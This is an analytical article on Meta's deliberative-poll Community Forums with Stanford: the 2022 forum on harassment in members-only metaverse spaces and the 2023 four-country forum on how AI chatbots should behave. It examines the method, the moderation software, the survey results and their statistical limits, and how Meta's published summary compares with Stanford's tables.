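# Meta's Community Forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab: the 2022 metaverse forum and the 2023 generative AI forum

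## How a deliberative poll works and why Meta commissioned one

Community Forums are public consultations that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, commissions on questions about its products. It held two early forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In December 2022, people from 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds accessed through a headset or screen. In October 2023, people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should interact with users. Meta did not have to follow either group's advice.

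Both forums were deliberative polls, in which organisers survey a representative sample of the public, give its members balanced reading, small-group discussion and a chance to question experts, and then survey them again. The political scientist James Fishkin, who directs the Stanford lab, came up with the method in 1988. Organisers hope the second survey comes close to what the whole public would think if people had the time, and a reason, to look into the subject.

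### Why Meta turned to deliberation

Meta started with a smaller project in a different format. From February to April 2022, according to Platformer's *Facebook's big new experiment in governance*, it gathered three groups of people to discuss climate content on Facebook, while watchdog groups were criticising its handling of climate denial. It hired the Behavioural Insights Team, a policy consultancy, to help. The groups discussed what to do about posts that may mislead readers about climate change but contain no false claim that a fact-checker could debunk. The 257 participants came from Brazil, France, India, Nigeria and the United States, according to Meta's *Our Community Forum on Climate Misinformation*.

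The participants heard from experts and then voted on whether to inform users (with a label, for example), reduce the spread of such posts, ban them, or do nothing. The Behavioural Insights Team reported that informing users was the most popular option in all five countries, and that participants generally disliked reducing the reach of posts because they thought it would cut off discussion. It also acknowledged that some participants had trouble telling a false claim from a misleading one, a distinction the question depended on.

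In November 2022 Brent Harris, Meta's vice president for governance, announced a far bigger exercise in *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums*. It would involve nearly 6,000 people in 32 countries. Their recommendations would not be binding, but Meta promised to publish the results with a response. Harris argued that rules could be better if more people had a voice in making them. The Behavioural Insights Team said this approach suits questions that directly affect users, that have no clear internal consensus, and that involve trade-offs reasonable people weigh differently.

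Meta chose the subject of the 2022 forum. It also picked the four countries for 2023, according to Stanford's report on that forum, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). Democracy Technologies, an online publication that observed the 2023 event, reported that Meta's generative AI and governance teams set the discussion topics together with Stanford. Stanford supplied the method and the software, and published the results. The Behavioural Insights Team helped to run the events, produced educational materials and analysed a sample of the 2023 discussions. Accounts of who ran the 2023 forum differ slightly. The Behavioural Insights Team says it "designed and delivered" the forum, while Democracy Technologies says Stanford administered it.

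### Neither an ordinary poll nor a citizens' assembly

An ordinary poll records what people think when the pollster calls, and often they have given the question little thought. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* attributes this to "rational ignorance": most people have little reason to spend hours studying a policy question, so they answer from headlines.

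A citizens' assembly also gives people time to learn and talk, but its members work towards joint recommendations. The climate pilot was a short citizens' assembly, and the Behavioural Insights Team afterwards listed deliberative polls among the formats it had yet to try. *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė's chapter for the OECD, likewise separates processes that produce citizens' recommendations from those that produce citizens' opinions. Participants in a deliberative poll don't have to agree. Fishkin stresses that they give their views in confidential questionnaires, which should protect them from pressure to conform to the group.

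A drawback of deliberative polls is that participants only answer the questions put to them, so the sponsor gets back mostly a table of average ratings. A citizens' assembly can write a proposal that nobody had thought of and explain it.

Fishkin also thinks that assemblies attract unrepresentative participants. In an interview for Peace Magazine's *The Magic Elixer of Democracy* (2026), he pointed to the French climate assembly, whose organisers sent 350,000 text messages to find 150 people willing to give the topic six months. Such people, he said, must care more about climate than the average citizen does. The criticism is fair, but it can also be made of Meta's forums, as the recruitment figures show.

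### From the first survey to the second

For the 2023 forum, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its opt-in panels in the four countries for the first survey. About a third of them, 5,476 people, said they would be interested in an online discussion. Of these, 3,974 were invited and 1,502 went into a control group, whose only task was to answer the second survey, which 1,108 of them did. The 1,545 people who took part, 9.4% of those first interviewed, had volunteered for both the panel and the weekend discussion.

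The participants then received briefing materials. The 2023 materials, about 50 pages plus videos, covered how chatbots work and the arguments for and against the proposals. Proposals are policy statements that participants rate from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). An advisory committee vetted the text. Fishkin's test for such a committee is whether its members, who disagree with one another, can all accept the document as balanced and accurate. The committee also provided many of the experts for the plenary sessions.

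Participants met for two sessions of about three hours each over the weekend of 28 and 29 October. Each session began in small groups, which discussed the proposals and wrote questions, and ended in a plenary where six experts answered questions the groups had chosen. Meta also expects the experts to correct any misinformation that comes up in the groups. After the last plenary, the participants filled in the second survey.

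Fishkin has sometimes used three surveys. Fishkin and Luskin (2007), in *Deliberative polling*, describe an extra questionnaire on arrival, which separates what people learn at home from what the weekend adds. Meta's forums used only two surveys, so any change in the ratings combines the effects of the reading, the discussion and the experts, and nobody can tell from the survey figures which of them caused it.

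Finally, YouGov weighted the sample, adjusting how much each person's answers counted until it matched the population on age, gender and education. Among the American participants, 68% had at least some higher education, so graduates' answers had to count for less. Chang and colleagues conclude that the results hold for the general population of each country. That follows only if people who sign up for a weekend about chatbots think like others of the same age, gender and education who don't, which weighting can't test.

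### Rooms without a human moderator

Trained moderators are expensive, and a forum in 19 languages would need many of them. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which the lab developed with Ashish Goel's Crowdsourced Democracy Team, does without them. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, who built the system, describe its current version in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026).

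As people arrive, the software assigns them at random to video rooms, ideally of 8 to 15 people. Microphones are muted by default, and participants click a button to speak. If no one else is speaking, they get 45 seconds; otherwise, they join a queue that everyone can see. Anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds, mostly to report sound problems or ask for an urgent clarification. After 20 seconds of silence, everyone in the room gets a prompt to speak. A participant who has been silent for longer, typically three minutes, gets a private prompt. Some of these prompts include the argument from the briefing that the room has discussed least.

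The participants can vote to move on to the next proposal, and the software moves them on if they exceed the allotted time by 20%. In the last 15 minutes they draft, rank and edit questions for the experts, then pick two.

The software checks a live transcript for incivility, using a word filter and an automatic toxicity score. When either one flags something, the software polls the other people in the room and sends the result to human supervisors outside the room, who can stop the offender from speaking or block them altogether. The software doesn't try to correct false statements, so a participant's factual error stands unless another participant or an expert points it out.

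The observer from Democracy Technologies, who sat in on a small number of rooms in October 2023, saw some problems. Many participants didn't realise they could end a turn early, so everyone sat in silence for the rest of the 45 seconds. A human moderator would have stepped in. Some people kept their cameras off and never spoke, however often the system prompted them. But participants also had real discussions. On whether users should be free to have romantic relationships with chatbots, one participant had no objection and cited the film *Her*. Another found the idea creepy, then wondered whether it might be less harmful than prostitution.

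There is decent evidence that using the Stanford platform instead of a human moderator doesn't distort the results. Gelauff and colleagues cite a trial in Finland in which researchers randomly assigned people to a face-to-face group with a human moderator, an ordinary video call with a human moderator, or the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings. A trial in Nepal, which used an audio-only version of the platform, mostly supported this finding. The trials are weaker evidence about the quality of the discussion, because opinions might shift as much in a dull group as in a lively one if the briefing and the experts account for most of the change.

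According to the platform's own records, 1,602 people spent a total of 3,243 hours in the rooms in 2023, or about two hours each out of a scheduled 3.8. In 2022 the average was about 2.4 hours out of a scheduled five. Dropouts lower these averages, though not by much in 2023. Dividing all of that year's hours among only the 1,545 people in Stanford's final count would raise the average to just 2.1. These figures exclude the plenary sessions.

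### How opinions moved

Average ratings can hide a lot. If everyone drops by one point, the average drops by one point, and it does the same if half the room swings one way and a slightly smaller half swings back. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, therefore looked at whether participants in the two Meta forums changed places relative to one another. They used a standard measure, Kendall's τ. Take every possible pair of people and check whether the one who gave a proposal the higher rating in the first survey also did so in the second:

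τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs

A τ of 1 means that nobody changed places, and 0 means that the first ranking does not help predict the second. In 2022 the median τ across questions was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for the control group, and participants had a lower τ on 69 of 71 questions. In 2023 the medians were 0.327 and 0.385, with participants lower on 41 of 44.

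The pattern is consistent, but the gap is small. The 2022 figures mean that about 65 in every 100 pairs kept their order in the control group, compared with 62 among the participants. Goyal and colleagues take the extra reshuffling as a sign that people reconsidered their positions. That may well be right, although people who answered more carelessly the second time would also produce a lower τ. Over a third of the pairs swapped places even in the control group, which had discussed nothing, and this suggests that many respondents didn't have very settled views on these questions to begin with.

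Deliberation also did not reliably bring people's opinions closer together. The spread of opinion among participants widened on 28 of the 71 questions in 2022, but on only 4 of 44 in 2023. It hardly ever widened in the control groups. People who started at the extremes moved towards the middle slightly more often if they had deliberated, and the effect was smaller in 2022.

It is harder to say why participants changed their views. Goyal and colleagues couldn't match the Meta transcripts cleanly to the survey questions, so they used a 2021 event for American students, which had no control group. A language model scored 6,232 statements from its discussions. A room's ratings of a proposal tended to rise when speakers had favoured it, and more so when they backed their views with examples. New arguments made no detectable difference. These findings are correlations from a different event on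 other topics, so we can't safely assume that Meta's discussions worked the same way.

### What the control group is for

People change their answers between two surveys for all sorts of reasons. They read the news, they have second thoughts, or the first survey itself gets them thinking. The control group is there to measure that background movement, and Stanford subtracts it:

Difference in differences = (participants after − participants before) − (control group after − control group before)

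One German result from 2023 shows why this matters. The proposal was that AI chatbots should be as humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed. German participants began at 2.76 on the 0-to-10 scale and ended at 2.07. A fall of that size would turn up by chance less than once in a thousand times if opinion hadn't really moved, and it would be easy to report it as Germans turning against humanlike chatbots once they had thought about them. But the German control group fell as well, from 3.53 to 3.02. So:

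(2.07 − 2.76) − (3.02 − 3.53) = −0.69 + 0.51 = −0.18

Chang and colleagues, working from unrounded figures, put the difference at −0.19, which is not statistically significant. Ratings in the control group, which did not deliberate, fell nearly three quarters as much as participants' ratings, so deliberation may have added a little to the fall, or nothing. In Brazil, participants' ratings of the same proposal fell by a similar amount, 0.61, but the control group's barely changed, and the difference (−0.52) is significant.

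The subtraction assumes that the two groups would have changed alike if neither had deliberated, but in Germany they differed from the start. Before the forum, the participants were 0.77 points more hostile to this proposal, and the two groups differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals. About 74% of the control group answered the second survey, while only 39% of the people invited to the forum completed it, so the participants were more heavily self-selected. Because their ratings started closer to zero, they also had less room to fall, which could hide some of the effect of deliberation.

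None of this affects the final rating. German participants were firmly against the idea after hearing the case for it, with a final rating of 2.07. Stanford counts such an opinion as a considered judgement whether or not it changed during deliberation.

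## The 2022 forum on bullying and harassment in the metaverse

In the 2022 forum, participants considered how far a platform owner such as Meta should police private virtual worlds. Meta had in mind Horizon Worlds, its virtual reality platform where people meet as avatars (animated figures they control) and build worlds for others to visit. Meta has since announced a plan to shut it down, according to 404 Media's *The People Left Behind by the Metaverse*. Some virtual worlds are public, while closed or "members-only" spaces require an invitation or membership. Harris said Meta focused on closed spaces so that the forum could advise on policy and product development.

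Harassment in virtual reality can feel physical, unlike a nasty comment. *Content Moderation in Multi-User Immersive Experiences*, a 2022 report from the think tank ITIF, gives the example of an avatar that invades another user's personal space and simulates a sexual assault. A group of users can also flood a world with verbal abuse.

The argument for leaving members-only spaces alone is that people join them by mutual consent and may want privacy. The argument for stepping in is that abuse in such an immersive setting may do serious harm. It's hard to satisfy both because, unless a member reports the abuse, a platform owner has to monitor everyone in a closed world to find it, including innocent members. Relying on reports would protect privacy better, but it doesn't work when the creator and the members are all happy with what goes on. In February 2022, Politico recounted, BuzzFeed News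 reporter Emily Baker-White built a world in Horizon Worlds for conspiracy content that Facebook would have banned. People who joined such a world for its content would have had little reason to report it.

Before Meta consulted the public, its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wanted the company's virtual worlds to have almost "Disney levels of safety", according to a Financial Times report that YouGov cited. Meta also already monitored its virtual worlds. YouGov said the company's moderation tools included a "comprehensive Horizon surveillance system".

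### Who took part

Fourteen survey firms recruited social media users from 32 countries in nine regions for a weekend of discussion in December 2022. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab presented them with 56 proposals, all of which Meta or another platform owner could carry out. In small groups, participants discussed 11 agenda items, including video capture, automatic speech detection, visible and invisible moderators, and training for the people who create spaces. Goyal and colleagues report that a control group of 6,101 people answered both surveys without deliberating.

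Sources differ on the number of participants. Gelauff and colleagues list 7,863 because they count everyone the organisers assigned to at least one room. Published results normally cover only people who completed both surveys, so Stanford's announcement gives the number as more than 6,300. Goyal and colleagues give the exact number as 6,342, which means that about a fifth of the people assigned to a room don't appear in the results. Meta gives the sample as 6,488 and doesn't explain the extra 146 people. Sources also differ on the number of languages. The Stanford lab says that people deliberated in 23, while Gelauff and colleagues and Goyal and colleagues both say 19. None of these sources explains the difference, though it has no obvious bearing on the results.

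The lab weighted the sample to represent the world's social media users, with China the main exception. That group is far larger than the group of people who own virtual reality headsets, but it leaves out everyone who isn't on social media. The format probably narrowed the sample further, because participants needed to be free for about five hours of scheduled small-group discussion and have a connection good enough for video. Gelauff and colleagues acknowledge that online events can shut out people who aren't comfortable with the technology or have nowhere quiet to sit. Weighting can't correct for that unless the survey firms also recorded those circumstances.

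### What participants wanted in members-only spaces

The lab's announcement gives the share of participants who supported each of the following measures before and after deliberation. The first would apply to members-only spaces in general, and the others only to those with repeated bullying or harassment.

| Proposal for members-only spaces | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Give platform owners access to video capture | 59% | 71% |
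| Warn users when they enter | 76% | 85% |
| Require creators to take a moderation course | 67% | 78% |
| Take action against creators | 57% | 67% |
| Make the space less visible to users | 53% | 63% |
| Stop creators making money from the space | 49% | 54% |
| Stop creators inviting more people | 43% | 49% |
| Ban creators from making more members-only spaces | 38% | 45% |
| Remove the space | 39% | 43% |

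The most popular measure, a warning on entry, also interferes least with people. It doesn't reduce members' privacy, and it makes their consent more meaningful because they know what to expect. Participants also wanted to stop the public from finding spaces with repeated abuse, though the lab's announcement doesn't include a percentage for this measure. Hiding these spaces would hurt creators who want more members, but existing members could stay.

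More surprisingly, participants were much keener on surveillance than on punishment. After deliberation, 71% would give the platform owner access to video from members-only spaces, including those with no history of trouble, but only 43% would remove a space where people had repeatedly bullied others. Perhaps they thought that video would help identify the culprits, whereas removing a space would also punish members who had done nothing wrong, though the ratings alone can't confirm this. The proposal, as worded in the lab's announcement, doesn't specify when the owner could look at the footage or how long it could keep it, so support for "access to video capture" doesn't amount to support for watching everyone all the time.

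Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab concluded that the recommendations were "not punitive" and that the sample "declined to endorse" the four harshest measures. The second description is odd for one of them, cutting off creators' income, because a majority (54%) supported it by the end. The lab doesn't say what level of support would count as an endorsement. Support for all four measures also rose over the weekend, by between 4 and 7 points, compared with 9 to 12 points for the others. Participants had started out much less willing to punish creators than to warn or train people.

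Although 43% of participants supported removing a space, the other 57% did not necessarily oppose it. Participants could also choose the midpoint of the scale or say that they had no opinion, so supporters of removal may even have outnumbered opponents.

The forum also covered public spaces, where participants worried less about privacy. The lab says that support for a platform role in preventing abuse there was clear from the outset and then rose significantly. Even in members-only spaces, most participants didn't think privacy was a strong enough reason to keep the platform owner out.

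### How far opinion moved

The shifts look smaller in the average ratings. Support for video access rose by 12 percentage points, but its mean rating rose by only 0.44, from 6.81 to 7.25 on the 0-to-10 scale. Support for action against creators rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and its mean rating by 0.51. This could happen if many people moved only from the middle of the scale to just above it.

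Some people also went from having no opinion to having one. Goyal and colleagues found that, averaged over 71 opinion questions, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3% to 3.3% among participants and from 9.4% to 7.6% in the control group. If the lab's percentages are shares of all participants, including those with no opinion, a proposal could gain a few points of support without any opponents changing sides. Such a shift could explain most or all of the 4-point rise for removing abusive spaces. It could hardly explain the 12-point rise for video access, unless far more people than usual had started without a view on that proposal.

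A bigger problem is that the announcement gives before-and-after figures only for participants. Without the control group's change on the same proposal, readers can't tell how much of the rise in support for video access came from deliberation. The lab describes the main increases as significant, but with more than 6,000 people even a small shift will pass a significance test.

There is better evidence that the weekend had some effect. Goyal and colleagues found that opinions reshuffled more among participants than in the control group, and that the change in the spread of opinions varied three times as much from question to question. That is hard to explain by people answering the same survey twice. But the result concerns the whole set of questions, and it doesn't show that deliberation made people more favourable to any particular measure.

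Whatever caused the rise, 71% of the people who finished the process supported video access.

### What participants learned and how they rated the event

The surveys included nine factual questions about the metaverse, bullying and harassment there, and how platforms can detect and deal with abuse. Scores rose by about ten percentage points on average, or roughly one more correct answer out of nine. This is a modest gain for a weekend of reading, discussion and expert panels. Still, on each topic the lab asked about, from the metaverse in general to what platforms were already doing about abuse, more than 70% of participants said they were confident in their knowledge.

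Participants also liked the event. More than 80% thought that the issue guide was balanced and that the experts presented different points of view in a balanced way. 78% felt that members of their small group had participated about equally, and 73% said that the platform had tried to make sure the group considered opposing arguments. Three quarters agreed that they had learned a lot about people very different from themselves. The share who felt that they had opinions worth listening to on these issues rose from 72% to 79%. Most participants (82%) would recommend the event to Meta as a way to make decisions, and 79% were confident that the company would take the results seriously.

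The ratings come from people who stayed to the end and whom the organisers had paid for their time. They leave out anyone who got bored or annoyed and left before the second survey. Most participants were also new to the subject, so they were better able to judge whether a discussion felt fair than whether the briefing had left something out. Only a little over 60% said the small groups and the process as a whole had helped them clarify their position. Some people evidently enjoyed the weekend and would recommend it without finding that it did much for their own thinking. The 79% who trusted Meta to take the results seriously were making a prediction they could not yet check.

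### Judging a product few people had tried

Most participants had probably never visited a virtual world of the kind they were making rules for. In 2022, according to Ipsos' *Enthusiasm for the metaverse and extended reality is highest in emerging countries*, only 52% of adults across 29 countries said they were familiar with the metaverse, and probably far fewer had used it. Direct figures on use are scarce. In a survey for AMT Lab's *Consumer Habits and Wants in AR, VR and the Metaverse*, an article from a research lab at Carnegie Mellon University, 12% of respondents had interacted with the metaverse. They may well have been more enthusiastic than the average social media user, as 94% wanted to be part of it. Horizon Worlds was short of visitors. VICE's *The Corporate Metaverse Can’t Compete* gives a first-hand account of its "mostly barren" worlds and cites reports that Meta was losing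 users by the hundreds of thousands.

People without experience of a technology may judge it by their opinion of the company behind it. Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021, and ITU's *Regulating the metaverse* (2023) reports that the new name had a major effect on public attitudes to the idea of a metaverse. Some participants may therefore have been judging Facebook as much as virtual reality. However, most participants were willing to let the company have video from private spaces, and they should have been less willing if they distrusted it.

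The results still have value despite the participants' inexperience. Everyone in the sample used social media, so many will have come across online bullying. A company that waits until most people have used a product before consulting them may also find it too late to change much. The results are more useful on the general trade-off between privacy and protection than on details that depend on having used the metaverse. Somebody who has only read a briefing can't easily tell how upsetting harassment by an avatar is, or whether friends would still talk freely in a private world if they knew that Meta could access the video.

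Sabri, Chen and colleagues observed events in social virtual reality and saw potential harm at 45% of them. Moderators dealt with only 24% of those incidents. These findings support the participants' view that platforms should do more. But the researchers could only count what happened at events they were able to attend, and abuse may be more or less common in members-only spaces.

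## The 2023 forum on AI chatbots in four countries

In October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old but many people had already tried a chatbot, Meta asked the public how chatbots should behave. It asked whether they should tell users that they are machines, what they should remember, how human they should seem, and whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with them.

Participants considered 38 proposals over the weekend. Chang and colleagues treat the event as four independent deliberations, because YouGov recruited each national sample separately and people talked only with others from their own country. The results only make sense country by country, since an average across Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States would not represent any real population.

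### From 16,344 people to 1,545

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Interested | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to take part | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Control group (both surveys) | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |

Stanford had aimed for 200 participants per country and got nearly twice that. Brazilians were the most likely to express interest (38%, compared with 30% of Germans) but the least likely to take part once invited (32%, compared with 44% in Spain).

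### Disclosure and personal data

Participants chose from four options for how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot. The most popular option in every country was a single notice when the user first registers, which 49% chose in Germany, 45% in Spain, 43% in Brazil and 39% in the United States.

More than nine in ten participants in each country wanted at least one notice, and only 3% to 5% thought disclosure unnecessary. They disagreed about how many reminders people would accept. In the United States, 56% wanted more than a single notice, either periodically or with every reply. Support for a reminder with every reply fell from 34% to 19% there and from 22% to 6% in Spain, perhaps because participants had by then imagined using such a chatbot.

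The table gives the percentage in favour of some of the other proposals after deliberation.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, even without informing the user | 30 | 25 | 38 | 34 |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed | 78 | 74 | 84 | 75 |
| The same, if the user can also see and delete the history | 83 | 81 | 88 | 78 |
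| Use other data, such as online activity | 65 | 32 | 59 | 43 |
| The same, with the user's permission | 83 | 58 | 80 | 71 |
| Be as humanlike as possible, even without informing the user | 24 | 15 | 19 | 19 |
| Be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | 63 | 58 | 62 | 52 |
| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship, not romance | 78 | 78 | 77 | 73 |
| Let informed users do as they like, including romance | 38 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
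| Let all users do as they like within legal bounds | 64 | 47 | 48 | 42 |

Participants objected much more to chatbots using past conversations secretly than to chatbots remembering them. Support for using past conversations without telling people fell in all four countries, and opposition in the United States rose from 36% to 52%. At least 78% of participants in each country were in favour when the proposal included notice and a right to delete.

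Majorities of 57% to 65% also wanted chatbots to prioritise standardised answers that don't rely on user data, which is in tension with their support for personalisation. Participants rated each proposal separately and never had to choose between the two, so a company could quote either result to defend its product.

### Humanlike chatbots and romance

Notice mattered just as much for humanlike design. When the question didn't mention notice, only Spain had a majority (54%) in favour of humanlike chatbots. When it did, all four countries had one, though the majority in the United States was only 52%. With 393 participants there, the usual margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so actual support could easily be below half.

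Surprisingly, most participants (between 56% and 71%) would let a chatbot use "conversational tactics" to get informed users to express their deepest thoughts and feelings. The proposal's stated purpose, offering "the greatest potential support", made it harder to oppose. A version with the stated purpose of keeping people on the app for longer might have been much less popular.

Participants were warier of romance with chatbots. Between 73% and 78% wanted chatbots trained to stick to friendly companionship, while about 37% would let even informed users have romantic relationships with them. Opposition to romantic use ranged from 43% in the United States to 51% in Germany, the only one of the four countries where a majority opposed it.

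The wording made a big difference here too. In Brazil, 64% would let people use chatbots in any legal way, whether informed or not. Only 38% supported the proposal that mentioned romance, although it applied only to informed users. Many people seem to like the general freedom but dislike its use for romance.

In Germany, support for romantic use rose from 26% to 37% while opposition stayed at about 50%, so the net gain came from people who had started in the middle or without an opinion.

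In the discussions it sampled, the Behavioural Insights Team found that participants in Spain and Brazil "felt strongly against" romantic relationships with chatbots. In the ratings, however, opposition was 47% in Spain and 46% in Brazil, both lower than in Germany. Perhaps the opponents in Spain and Brazil were more outspoken, or the sampled discussions were unusual.

Age divided people more than nationality did. Before the forum, support for a group of proposals that included romantic use was about 20 to 40 percentage points higher among Americans under 45 than among older Americans, and much of that gap remained afterwards. The four countries' figures for romantic use by informed users differed by only about one point.

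Participants applied the same principle to people who use chatbots to help with their human relationships. Between 52% and 62% approved of this if the other person knows about the AI's help, but only 18% to 29% approved if the other person doesn't know.

### Sources and offensive answers

Majorities in all four countries wanted chatbots to rely on peer-reviewed science, major news outlets and recognised global authorities such as the World Health Organization. Support for letting chatbots draw on the perspectives of national organisations was 61% to 70% if perspectives that conflict with human rights or marginalise some groups were excluded, and 30% to 44% without that exception. The Behavioural Insights Team noted that Brazilians put more weight on local perspectives than participants in the other countries did. Brazil also had the highest support (77%) for using perspectives from the country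 that created the chatbot.

Between 66% and 73% of participants wanted chatbots to be predictable and inoffensive by default. More would let an entertaining character say things that some people find offensive (45% to 53%) than would let an assistant do so (33% to 41%). In Germany, about 60% of men and 35% of women supported such proposals.

### How much deliberation changed

Chang and colleagues calculated the difference in differences (the participants' change minus the control group's) for 36 proposals in each country. Of the 144 tests, 30 were significant at the 5% level, including ten at the 1% level. If deliberation had no effect, chance alone would have produced about seven significant results at the 5% level and one or two at the 1% level.

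Deliberation changed some opinions, but several of the 30 significant results could be flukes, and Chang and colleagues report no correction for running so many tests. The effects also varied by country, with 11 significant results in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States, where chance alone would produce about two.

The findings on past conversations are the most convincing because they recur in three countries. Relative to the control group, participants in Brazil, Spain and the United States became less favourable to using past conversations without notice, and more favourable to using them with notice and a right to delete. The Brazilian shift against use without notice was the largest of all 144 shifts, at 1.15 points on the 0-to-10 scale. No other proposal produced a significant change in more than two countries.

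Support for one proposal, that chatbots should draw on international organisations' perspectives even when these conflict with local ones, fell in Brazil and rose in Spain. Both changes were statistically significant. This may be a real national difference, given what the Behavioural Insights Team heard in Brazil, but the result might not remain significant after a correction for multiple tests.

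With only a few hundred people in each group, shifts of less than about 0.4 points rarely reached significance, so deliberation may still have changed views on the proposals in the other 114 tests.

The German results need more caution. Goyal and colleagues state that the organisers randomly assigned people to be participants or controls, which should have made the two groups similar. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, the groups differed significantly at the start on six of 108 comparisons, about what chance would produce. In Germany, they differed on 13 of 36. Chang and colleagues call these differences small, but the largest, on romantic use by informed users, was 1.1 points, slightly more than the largest effect they attribute to deliberation in Germany.

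Five of Germany's eight significant effects concern proposals on which participants and controls already differed in the first survey, and in all five the gap then shrank or reversed. One of the five is the apparent growth in German tolerance for chatbot romance. A gap that is partly due to chance in the first survey will tend to shrink in the second, with or without a weekend of discussion. In Brazil, participants were already more hostile than controls to the secret use of past conversations, and the gap then widened, which is much harder to explain by chance.

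### Whether the participants resembled their countries

Chang and colleagues use the similar starting opinions of participants and controls to check whether the samples were representative. The comparison is useful for checking who turned up, but it's a poor test of how well they represented the public, because the controls had also said they were interested in a weekend of online discussion. Both groups leave out the people who weren't interested, who were two thirds of those interviewed.

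Comparing the participants with outside surveys is a better test, and on chatbot use they look unusual. Before the forum, 59.5% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or something similar. Pew Research Center's *The share of Americans who say they use ChatGPT* reports that only 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT, based on a July 2023 survey of 5,057 people. That survey took place three months before the forum and asked about a single chatbot, but these differences seem too small to explain a threefold gap. Among the forum's German participants, 62% had used chatbots, while *Prevalence and acceptance of generative AI in Germany and in German workplaces*, from the think tank bidt, put use of generative AI that summer at about a third of German internet users.

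However, a Bank of America survey produced a result almost identical to the forum's, according to *59% of U.S. internet users are already on ChatGPT, BofA survey finds* (Pastis, 2023). Pew's figure is probably the better guide to the whole population. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, so nearly every adult has a chance of selection, as Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT* explains. This isn't true of YouGov's opt-in panels.

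This could affect the results, at least in the United States. Before deliberating, American chatbot users were about 20 points more favourable than non-users to humanlike chatbots, and 20 to 30 points more favourable to letting people use chatbots as they like, including for romance. If only 18% of the sample had been users, and the gap on humanlike design had stayed at 20 points, support for humanlike chatbots with notice would have been about 44% instead of 52%. This calculation is rough, and the gaps narrowed a little over the weekend, but it suggests that the American public was more cautious than the forum's participants.

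The results with large majorities are more reliable. With an eight-point error, most Americans would still have wanted notice and a right to delete, which 78% supported. People with less experience of chatbots would probably have been even less keen on romance with them. The forum gives decent evidence of what each public would broadly accept, but not enough to support Chang and colleagues' claim to speak for the general population on every proposal.

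### Meta's summary and Stanford's tables

Meta announced the results in April 2024. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer, Meta's governance director at the time, listed four key findings and linked them to the company's plans.

The finding on humanlike design is accurate. After deliberation, a majority in each country accepted it if users are informed. The finding on past conversations is only partly right. Broxmeyer wrote that a majority supported using them as long as people are informed, and that agreement "rose as a result of the deliberations". A majority did support this, but support rose only in Spain (by 11 points) and the United States (by 7), and fell slightly in Brazil (by 0.4) and Germany (by 2.6). The American rise can't be attributed to deliberation, because the average rating increased by 0.09 among both participants and the control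 group. The effect was significant only in Spain. Support for a different version of the proposal, which included a right to delete, rose in all four countries.

Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, describes an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations if users are aware of it. Support was broad, at 74% to 84%, but about one in seven Germans and Americans opposed the idea.

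Broxmeyer also wrote that participants' "perspectives changed" by as much as 20.5% on some questions, but the largest shift on any policy proposal in any country was about 16 points. The 20.5 figure matches a gain in factual knowledge, not a change in views on how chatbots should behave. The share of German participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" (to make things up) rose from 39.5% to 60.0%, or 20.5 percentage points.

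The evidence is stronger for the claim that opinions often moved towards consensus. Goyal and colleagues found that the variance, or spread, of participants' ratings fell by more than 10% on 20 of 44 questions, compared with only six in the control group.

Broxmeyer's key findings don't mention romance, though limiting chatbots to friendly companionship was among the most popular proposals in every country. They also omit the growing opposition to using past conversations without notice. Someone who read only this summary would learn mostly what participants were willing to allow. Meta didn't conceal the other results, since Stanford released its full report at the same time and Broxmeyer referred readers to it.

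### Learning or persuasion

Broxmeyer's first finding was that a majority in each country thought AI had a positive impact after deliberating, a larger share than before. The share rose from 77.6% to 81.7% in Brazil, 56.4% to 61.0% in Germany, 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain and 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States, the only country without a majority beforehand. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), the measure combines three questions, about everyday life, work and personal life. The lab also recorded rises in Meta's later forums.

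Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said in Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* that the shift "underscores the value of informed discussion". *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People*, a commentary in the advertising trade publication MediaPost, suggested that companies could benefit from teaching consumers about the technology through ad campaigns.

Participants' average share of correct answers to five factual questions rose by about 11 points in Germany, 9 in Spain and the United States, and 4 in Brazil. Participants also became more aware of some drawbacks of chatbots. Agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by 11 points in Spain and 12 in the United States, and concern about privacy rose in all four countries. This greater awareness suggests that the forum did more than promote chatbots.

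But participants didn't learn enough for knowledge to be an obvious explanation for the change in their views. After the briefing and the weekend, fewer than half in any country could pick out an accurate definition of how chatbots work, and in Brazil the share fell slightly. Participants in countries with larger gains in knowledge also didn't warm to AI more. Germans learned the most, yet their view of AI improved by about as much as the Brazilians' did. Four countries are too few to show whether people who learned more also changed their minds more, which would require comparing individual participants.

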